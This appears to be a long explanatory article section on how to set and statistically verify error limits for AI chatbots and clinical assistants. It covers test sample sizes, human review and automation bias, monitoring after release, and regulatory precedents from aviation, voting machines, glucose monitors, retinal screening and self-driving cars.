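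Testing subgroups separately requires many more cases. If the shop divides 299 error-free answers equally among five groups of customers, the bound for each group is about 5%. Showing that each group meets the 1% limit takes 299 error-free answers per group, or 1,495 in total.

The shop also has to decide what happens if only some groups pass. If it launches only when all five pass, a chatbot at the limit in any group has at most a 5% chance of approval. But a chatbot with an error rate of 0.1% in every group will pass all five tests only 22% of the time. If the shop launches separately for each group that passes, and all five are at the limit, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is 23%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests a Bonferroni correction for such cases, which divides the permitted 5% among the tests. Each test is then allowed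 1%, so every group needs 459 error-free answers.

Repeating the test also makes it easier to pass by luck. A chatbot exactly at its limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Using new questions doesn't prevent this, because each set gives the chatbot another chance to pass by luck. The shop can decide in advance to allow ten attempts and limit the chance of a lucky pass to 0.5% on each, which keeps the total risk within 5%. Each attempt then requires 528 error-free answers instead of 299.

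Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certification scheme that lets developers retrain and retest a model that fails, so the scheme would need a rule for repeated attempts. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) corrects for two attempts on the same cases by halving the risk allowed for each and then requires at least 73 error-free cases.

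### Stopping early and choosing a threshold

Extending a test after a bad result is also a second attempt, though a less obvious one. Suppose the shop plans a 299-case test that allows no errors, finds one error, and continues to 473 cases because a test of that length allows one. Each test on its own has a 5% risk of passing a chatbot whose error rate is at the limit, but using them in succession raises the risk to 7.6%.

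Sequential testing lets the shop check the results after every answer without this penalty. Abraham Wald's version from the 1940s compares two hypotheses, for example that the chatbot's error rate is 0.5% (good) or 1% (bad). Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each error halves them. To limit the public's risk to 5% and the developer's to 20%, the shop passes the chatbot if the product of these factors reaches 16 and fails it if the product drops to 0.21.

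A chatbot that makes no errors passes after 551 answers, and each error adds about 138 to that number. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 1,230 answers if the chatbot is good and 690 if it is bad, while a fixed-length test with similar risks takes about 1,940. The shop must set the stopping rule in advance, ask questions in random order and keep the chatbot unchanged throughout. It should also set a maximum length, because a test can by chance last much longer than average.

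A chatbot that can abstain needs a confidence threshold as well as a test. Conformal risk control uses marked examples to choose one. In its basic form, it assigns a loss of 1 to each wrong answer and 0 to each right answer or abstention, then selects the lowest threshold at which

(total loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

With 999 examples and a 1% limit, the threshold can let through at most nine wrong answers. The method then guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most 1%, averaged over all the sets of examples the shop might have drawn. It assumes that future questions resemble the examples and that raising the threshold never increases the loss. A change in products or customers can break the first assumption.

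That guarantee is weaker than an upper confidence bound, which is about 1.6% for nine errors in 999 cases. The shop may have drawn unusually easy examples and so set the threshold too low. The error rate is also calculated over all questions, including those the chatbot declines to answer, so frequent abstentions can hide a high error rate among the answers it does give.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) instead limits both the error rate among answers the AI releases and the probability of choosing a rule that exceeds that error limit. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) requires the upper bound on the error rate to meet the limit and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds it tries. With 20 thresholds and a 1% limit, each threshold would need 597 error-free answers instead of 299. For an exact guarantee, the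 method picks candidate thresholds using one set of cases and certifies them on another. The extra cases are worthwhile where one badly chosen threshold could harm many people before anyone notices.

### Limits too low to test

Some limits are too strict for any practical test to verify. Showing at 99% confidence that a system errs at most once in a billion cases, a figure familiar from aviation, takes about 4.6 billion error-free cases. Levy and Perl propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to stray from the true one. With a margin of one in a billion, this method requires ln 100/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases. That is 500 million times as many, because the inequality covers any quantity between 0 and 1 and doesn't account for how little results vary when errors are very rare.

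In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They noted an exception for systems that handle few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. A language model might qualify, since many copies can answer at once, but someone still has to check the answers. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of right answers would produce 138 million false alarms in 4.6 billion cases.

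The rarer a failure must be, the more test cases it takes to show that the limit is met. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles. That is close to the target, but one death would raise it to about 435 million, and software updates make it less clear that the early miles still count.

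Crashes are common enough to compare much sooner than deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, this comes to about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be luck. The comparison doesn't establish the death rate, because the crashes a system avoids may not be the deadly ones.

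Testing alone can't support claims about very rare errors, and other evidence has limits too. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failure, the odds that it will run that long again are about even. A stronger claim needs strong evidence from before the test. A developer's record provides little, since even after ten successful products out of ten, and with no other information, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Backup systems often fail on the same difficult inputs as the main system, and a mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Combining these sources helps, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

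A search for a particular flaw can be far more informative than random questions. In Kaur's example, expert testers have a 90% chance of provoking a harmful answer from an unsafe model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. If they fail, the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable fall by a factor of nine. About 4,400 harmless answers to routine prompts would provide the same evidence if the unsafe model answered 0.1% of such prompts harmfully and the acceptable one 0.05%. Evaluators can learn how often the testers succeed by having them examine a model known to have the flaw.

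Designers can also add a separate check so that the AI itself has to meet a looser limit. Suppose a hospital wants its drug assistant to give at most one dangerous overdose per million answers, which would take about three million error-free cases to show directly. If a separate program blocks any dose above a fixed maximum and misses at most one dangerous overdose in 1,000, the assistant can be allowed to suggest one in every 1,000 answers. The hospital can test each of these two limits with 2,995 error-free cases. It has to test the blocking program on the kinds of overdose the assistant suggests, since a fixed maximum for adults would not stop a fatal dose for a child.

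## Can human review and monitoring justify a higher error rate?

The separate check on the hospital's drug assistant could be a person instead of a program. If the system gets a share *p* of answers wrong and reviewers catch and correct a share *d* of those errors, the residual error rate is

*p*(1 − *d*).

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same formula, with *d* depending on the reviewer's effort. If the hospital wants at most 1% of answers to be wrong after review, it can approve a system with an error rate of up to 1%/(1 − *d*).

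| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Highest error rate before review |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A third | 1.5% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |

The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on *d*. If the hospital's reviewers catch only a third of errors, rather than the 95% it assumed, a system with a 20% error rate will leave 13.3% of answers wrong. The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they do this to a share *f* of right answers, they add (1 − *p*)*f* to the residual error rate.

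### How many errors do reviewers catch?

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 American primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy. If reviewers miss two thirds of errors, a 1% limit on errors after review would allow an error rate of only 1.5% in the drafts.

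One reason for such results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six imaginary patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group got the top diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where neither received altered advice, the first group got about 62% of the other three right. Part of the gap comes from losing useful help, and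 the trial had no group working without AI to show how much came from automation bias.

An older experiment gives a more direct estimate of *d*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists still gave the right one 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

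Results for human-AI teams look much better in the ear endoscopy study described earlier, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where clinicians with AI support corrected 384 errors and introduced only 46. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. In those cases, professors switched to the AI's diagnosis 65.8% of the time, senior residents 84.0% and junior residents 79.7%. Switching was mostly justified, because the AI had diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly.

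*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring automation bias by counting correct first judgements that people abandon for wrong advice. At most 13 of the 46 reversals can be automation bias, because only in those had the AI disagreed with the clinician's first diagnosis. In the other 33, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct answer, and the researchers attribute the change to clinicians reading the same image differently three months later.

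However, the clinicians made things worse as a check on the AI, getting 9.9% of the images wrong with its advice, compared with 5% for the AI alone. When junior residents rejected its diagnosis, they were right only 16.7% of the time, and professors 42.3%. The test used only images on which two specialists had agreed, so it left out the hard cases where a clinician's judgement might have helped most. But other research also gives little reason to assume that adding a person improves on the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians working with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not demonstrably better than the AI alone.

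Doctors may defer to AI less in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes that doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference, which suggests that they didn't simply copy its assessments. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it doesn't show what share of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

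*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI must be for different nurses. The model multiplies the AI's error rate by the share of its advice that nurses follow. To keep the resulting error rate below 10%, the AI must be at least 89.4% accurate for novices on complex tasks and 80.6% accurate for nurses with ten years' experience on simple ones. Review therefore raises the AI's permitted error rate from 10% to only 10.6% in the first case, but to 19.4% in the second.

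The study included no nurses. Tajima estimated how reliance rises with accuracy from nine data points, all from experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcome of speed dates, and based the effects of experience and complexity on theory. The gap between novices and experienced nurses is therefore largely an assumption, and Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative. The basic model also assumes that nurses are always right when they overrule the AI. In a second version without this assumption, experienced nurses who are right only 70% of the time on their own can't keep errors on simple tasks below 10%, however accurate the AI is, because they would sometimes overrule even a perfect one.

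### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A careful check is useful for one draft in ten if 10% of drafts contain an error, but for only one in a thousand if 0.1% do. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost later if an error is missed. In the paper's main example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later.

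| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the rate of errors that get through until it is good enough to need no checking. Under other assumptions about how people search, that rate isn't exactly constant. A hospital can't measure *d* with one AI and assume the same figure for a more accurate one.

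Reviewers catch fewer errors when they overestimate the AI's accuracy. If they believe that an AI with a 10% error rate errs only 1% of the time, they check for less than a minute and let through 8.5%. Lijo tested this prediction with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, but 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure when the instructions gave a rate ten times too low. People may react differently, but a hospital that advertises its AI's accuracy to reviewers takes the same risk.

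The model also assumes that reviewers care about the 600 minutes, but other people often have to spend them. Paying reviewers for accurate work helps less as the AI improves, because they can accept everything and still be right nearly every time. Yin and colleagues show that with a fixed reward per correct answer, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, so it rises at least tenfold when the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, a company may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers more engaged.

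Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the drafts and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for paying attention then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. The hospital can also use planted errors to measure *d*. If its reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 72% of such errors. A 1% limit after review would then allow an error rate of about 3.6% before review, not the 5% calculated from the observed 80%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the hospital has to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient.

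### Convincing errors and the cost of checking

Citing sources can make an AI's wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

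Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no false statement to check. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI drafted a reply suggesting the drug might require changes to her diet. Her physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked the draft for false statements could easily have approved it.

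Thorough checking can also take longer than doing the task. Suppose a doctor needs four minutes to write a reply and three to check a draft, and has to rewrite 30% of drafts from scratch. The average reply then takes 3 + 0.3 × 4, or 4.2 minutes. The doctor can save time only by checking less, which lowers *d*. Tim Burdick, a physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, guesses that doctors would have to change less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations but haven't yet measured how long editing takes.

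Unused drafts can also add to the work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages were never answered.

### When review works

A reviewer needs evidence that the AI didn't select. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Reviewers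 can also produce some of the evidence themselves by deciding before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which people who had to do this relied less on wrong advice.

The reviewer must also have the time and ability to judge the answer. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still accepted them about half the time. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it. The clinicians in the ear study had up to a minute for each image but took a median of three seconds, with or without the AI.

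Finally, reviewers must be able to detect the error. An automatic citation checker can catch an invented court case by searching a database, but a plausible dose that is wrong for a particular patient is harder to detect. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out. The format of the explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses, while step-by-step reasoning led to more appropriate reliance.

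If a hospital can't meet these conditions, or hasn't measured *d*, it should assume that review catches no errors and require the AI to meet the limit without it. Review may still prevent some harm, but the hospital has no basis for approving a higher error rate because of it.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring doesn't correct an answer that a customer has already acted on, so it can't justify a higher limit the way review can. But it can shorten the time a bad system stays in use, which may justify approving a system on less evidence.

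The basic method is to take a random sample of the answers that reach people and grade them by the same rules as in the original test. A control chart plots the number of errors each week against an alarm level set in advance. Suppose 1% of the shop's replies contain an error and an unnoticed change raises this to 2%. Each of the alarm levels below would produce a false alarm about once every 14 to 18 months if the rate stayed at 1%.

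| Replies audited a week | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm each week at 2% | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 21% | 4.7 weeks |
| 500 | 11 | 42% | 2.4 weeks |
| 1,300 | 22 | 81% | 1.2 weeks |

The shop would therefore have to audit about 1,300 replies to detect the rise within a week. Whether a larger audit is worth the money depends on the harm done before the rise is detected. If the shop sends 10,000 replies a week, the rise causes 100 extra errors a week. That adds up to about 470 extra errors before the alarm with 200 audits a week, or 240 with 500. If each error costs $50, the larger audit saves about $11,500 per rise. If each audit costs $2, the additional 300 cost $600 a week, so they pay for themselves if such rises happen more than once every 19 weeks or so.

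The shop can also reduce false alarms from a small audit by combining weeks. If it checks 200 replies a week and sets the alarm at six errors, over four weeks it has a 62% chance of noticing the rise and a 6% risk of a false alarm. If it instead adds up the four weeks and sets the alarm at 15 errors in 800 replies, it is about as likely to notice the rise, but the risk of a false alarm falls below 2%. However, a sudden large rise could go unnoticed until the end of the four weeks.

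Complaints take less work to collect. If customers report 2% of errors, the shop would receive about two complaints a week at the old error rate and four at the new one, so a week of complaints would be as informative as an audit of 200 replies. But this works only if customers keep reporting the same share of errors, and they rarely report errors they haven't noticed, such as a guarantee that doesn't exist. Complaints and incident reports are most useful for finding severe errors that are too rare to appear in a random sample. The shop should investigate each severe error instead of waiting for a trend.

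After a model update, the shop should repeat its approval test with new questions, because even 4,000 audited replies from the previous version don't establish the new version's error rate. It should also ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed and give notice of changes. If people review the replies, the shop needs to measure *d* again, since the new version may make different mistakes. Dropping review also requires evidence. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 0.85%, and showing that an AI is that accurate takes 352 audited drafts in a row without an error.

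The shop should decide before launch what an alarm will trigger, just as it does with the limit itself. For example, after one alarm, staff could check every reply about product safety and double the next audit. The shop could switch the chatbot off after a second alarm within a month, or after a single reply that tells someone to keep using a recalled kettle. The person who makes that decision shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the chatbot. The shop also needs enough trained staff to take over, because without them even a clear withdrawal rule is hard to follow.

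### Releasing early or testing more

Releasing a system early can reveal problems that tests miss, such as questions nobody expected, and lets people benefit sooner. But users may be harmed by errors before anyone finds them. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, faces the same tradeoff when it decides how much uncertainty to accept before approval. Grading 1,300 answers before launch would expose a 2% error rate about as reliably as grading 1,300 afterwards, without harming any customers.

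Early release therefore makes sense where errors are found quickly, cost little and can be corrected. Compensating customers for 470 wrong replies would cost the shop about $23,500. If a hospital's drug assistant made 470 extra errors at an average of $20,000 each, they would cost $9.4 million, and some of the injuries would be irreversible.

As with scans, the hospital can test the assistant on real questions before anyone acts on its answers. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* similarly argues for testing, in an isolated system, AI that handles patients' messages before connecting it to live records. Such a test doesn't show how nurses would respond to the answers, so the hospital would still need to test their review with planted errors.

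The shop can reduce the risk by releasing the chatbot gradually. If the chatbot starts with 500 of the shop's 10,000 weekly replies and the shop audits all of them, it will detect an error rate of 2% instead of 1% in an average of 2.4 weeks. By then, customers will have received about 12 extra wrong replies. Auditing 500 replies a week after a full launch would take just as long to detect the problem, and customers would have received about 240.

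## How have regulators set numerical error limits before?

Regulators have set numerical error limits for aircraft, voting machines, glucose monitors and an AI system that screens for eye disease. The UK considered one for self-driving vehicles and decided against it. How regulators chose and checked these limits helps show which uses of a language model could have one too.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by severity and gives each class its own limit.

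| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each limit applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole aircraft. If the limits allow the same expected loss from each class of failure, as the shop's limits did earlier, they imply that a catastrophic failure is a million times as bad as a minor one.

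The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, explains the difficulty with this target: nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until they have analysed every system on board. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them:

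1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 90 million hours in 30 years. One catastrophic condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 of them would cause about nine accidents. The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe, but it doesn't treat them as goals for the accident rate.

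Manufacturers show that they meet the limit mainly by analysis, since testing alone would take billions of hours. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. The calculation is wrong if one event, such as a fire, can disable both, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such events. It also forbids designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and it doesn't accept a calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

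Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical limits, but the evidence is weaker for software. The FAA's figures cover only "statistically controllable" hazards. For complex software, manufacturers also rely on development assurance, which means checking the requirements, design and finished product step by step. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's standard, but this depends on what counts as a failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software was working as its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to wrong data from one sensor.

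The FAA also restricts how far manufacturers can rely on pilots to make up for a failure. The pilot's response must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks. If a design doesn't meet the limit, the FAA won't certify it until the manufacturer changes it or shows in another way that it complies. Hospitals that count on reviewers to catch an AI's errors could adopt a similar rule about how much they can rely on those reviewers.

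### Voting machines

American regulators measure voting machine errors per ballot position, which is any place on the ballot where a voter could make a mark. Misreading a blank position also counts as an error. The Federal Election Commission's *Voting System Standards* (2001) set a target of one error in 10 million positions and a maximum of one in 500,000. On ballots with 50 positions, the maximum allows one misread position per 10,000 ballots. The commission chose this maximum because a machine that met it would identify the right winner in almost every election.

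Laboratories tested the machines with Wald's sequential test, accepting a 5% risk of passing a machine whose error rate was at the maximum and a 5% risk of failing one at the target. A machine passed once it had read 1,549,703 positions without an error, and failed if it made an error before reaching 26,997. If its first error came between those points, it had to reach 3,126,404 positions without a second error to pass. A manufacturer whose machine failed could correct the cause and repeat the whole test.

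The current federal guidelines are simpler and stricter. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2023-02 Minimum Ballot Positions* (2023), a voting system must read at least 10 million positions without an error. A machine that averages one error per 10 million positions, the old target rate, had about a 95% chance of passing the old test but has only a 37% chance of passing the new one. Even so, an error-free result shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about one in 3.3 million.

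That result covers the whole system, which may include several kinds of scanner, so the commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.1* also requires each type of counting device to read at least 1,670,000 positions without error. The guidelines are voluntary, but most states use at least part of them, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by the voting machine maker ES&S.

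Testing on this scale is practical because testers know what is on every ballot and can run the same ballots through the machine many times. Repetition works for random errors, which were the main concern of the 2001 test, but a test of a language model also needs a wide range of questions.

The test also relies on the manufacturer's published definition of a valid mark, so a machine can pass even if it misses a faint tick that a person would have counted as a vote.

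### Glucose monitors

Continuous glucose monitors track the blood sugar of people with diabetes, and some send their readings to devices that dose insulin automatically. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out the accuracy requirements, which date from the agency's 2018 decision on the Dexcom G6. Manufacturers must run a clinical study comparing the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The requirements for adults depend on the monitor's reading, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

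| Monitor's reading | Readings close to the blood value | Readings not far off |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Each percentage applies to the lower 95% confidence bound, so a small study needs better results than a large one. To meet the 85% requirement, a monitor would need about 87% of its readings to be within 15 mg/dL in a study of 1,000 independent readings, or about 92% in a study of 100.

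The two tolerances sort errors by severity, so small errors may be fairly common but large ones must be rare. The FDA allows none of the most dangerous errors in the study. No reading may be above 180 when the blood value is below 70, because it could lead someone whose blood sugar is already low to take insulin. Nor may a reading be below 70 when the blood value is above 180. A study without such errors still can't guarantee that they never happen.

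Monitors can also fail by giving no reading, much as a chatbot can decline to answer too often. The FDA therefore doesn't allow data gaps that would stop a connected device from working as intended. The agency lists the risks that the requirements address, such as wrong treatment decisions, but doesn't derive the percentages from those risks.

A monitor that fails to meet any one requirement falls into class III, the FDA's strictest category, and needs premarket approval. Under the same regulation, the FDA also lists a type of monitor intended only for people who make their own treatment decisions and don't use automated insulin dosing.

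### AI screening for diabetic eye disease

The closest precedent for approving a language model is IDx-DR. In 2018, it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness, and reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it reports that instead.

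*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial with 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The researchers discussed their goals for sensitivity and specificity with the FDA and fixed them before the trial. Sensitivity is the share of people with the target disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

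| | Goal | Lower confidence bound had to exceed | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The trial would have failed if either lower confidence bound had been too low. The results were above both goals, but the trial didn't establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%. The results are compatible with the system missing up to 18% of people with the disease. If the FDA had applied the 85% goal to the confidence bound, as it does with its limits for glucose monitors, IDx-DR would have failed.

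Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the goals to regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. They don't calculate the goals from the harm from a missed case, but they do give reasons for tolerating some misses. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had found only 33% to 73% of cases when measured against the same standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes had the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR also detected 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight, so most of the cases it missed were milder.

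The company that made IDx-DR funded the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company, so the safeguards against bias mattered. An outside firm locked the system before the trial and kept the company from accessing it. Three expert readers graded more detailed photographs without seeing the AI's results, and their majority decided each grade.

The researchers also reported the cases they had to leave out. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no expert grade. If the AI had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower bound still above 75%. The system rejected the photographs from another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 83%, although a clinic could avoid the harm by sending patients whose photographs are rejected to a specialist.

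An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. The researchers suggest the system did worse in clinics partly because staff with four hours' training took the photographs, and partly because the experts could see more of the retina than the AI could. If the FDA had relied on the laboratory result, it would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases instead of about 13%.

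### Self-driving vehicles

Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes requiring only that the vehicles match these drivers. This is still stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

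The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Deployments in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results in the near future. Collision risk varies between types of road, so a benchmark is hard to choose, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

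The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behaviour that assessors can look for in simulations, on test tracks and on roads, such as obeying traffic laws and anticipating hazards. One principle is meant to prevent a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which an overall collision target could hide. The government can refuse to authorise a vehicle that fails the assessment. It must also report each year on how authorised vehicles perform, and it can impose sanctions. The principles may still change, since the consultation closed only on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

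The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, which is plausible but unproven. A person who drives well in a test will probably cope with most other roads, because people who have one driving skill tend to have the others. A machine could pass the same test and then fail in a situation that no person would find difficult. The annual reports will therefore be important for testing this assumption.

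### What makes a numerical limit workable

Numerical limits are easiest to apply when a system can produce only a few kinds of output. A voting machine reads a position as marked or blank, and IDx-DR has three possible results. Having so few outputs also makes it possible to count omissions. When IDx-DR misses a case, its result is plainly wrong, whereas a chatbot describing the same retinal photograph might never mention the damage.

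The regulators also had an agreed way to establish the truth and a clear unit of exposure, such as a flight hour or a patient. Where errors varied widely in potential harm, as with aircraft and glucose monitors, severity classes kept averages from hiding the dangerous ones. Developers knew the limit before the test, so nobody could adjust it to fit the results.

A general chatbot lacks most of these conditions, but a hospital can recreate them by narrowing the intended use, for example by limiting its drug assistant to looking up standard doses instead of answering free-form questions.

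| Condition | General medical chatbot | Dose lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded output | Any text | A dose, or a referral to a pharmacist |
| Agreed truth | Experts may disagree | The hospital's current dosing guide |
| Unit of exposure | Answers with one claim or dozens | One request for a dose |
| Severity classes | Harm depends on how the reader interprets the answer | Size and direction of the dosing error |
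| Number fixed before the test | Possible | Possible |

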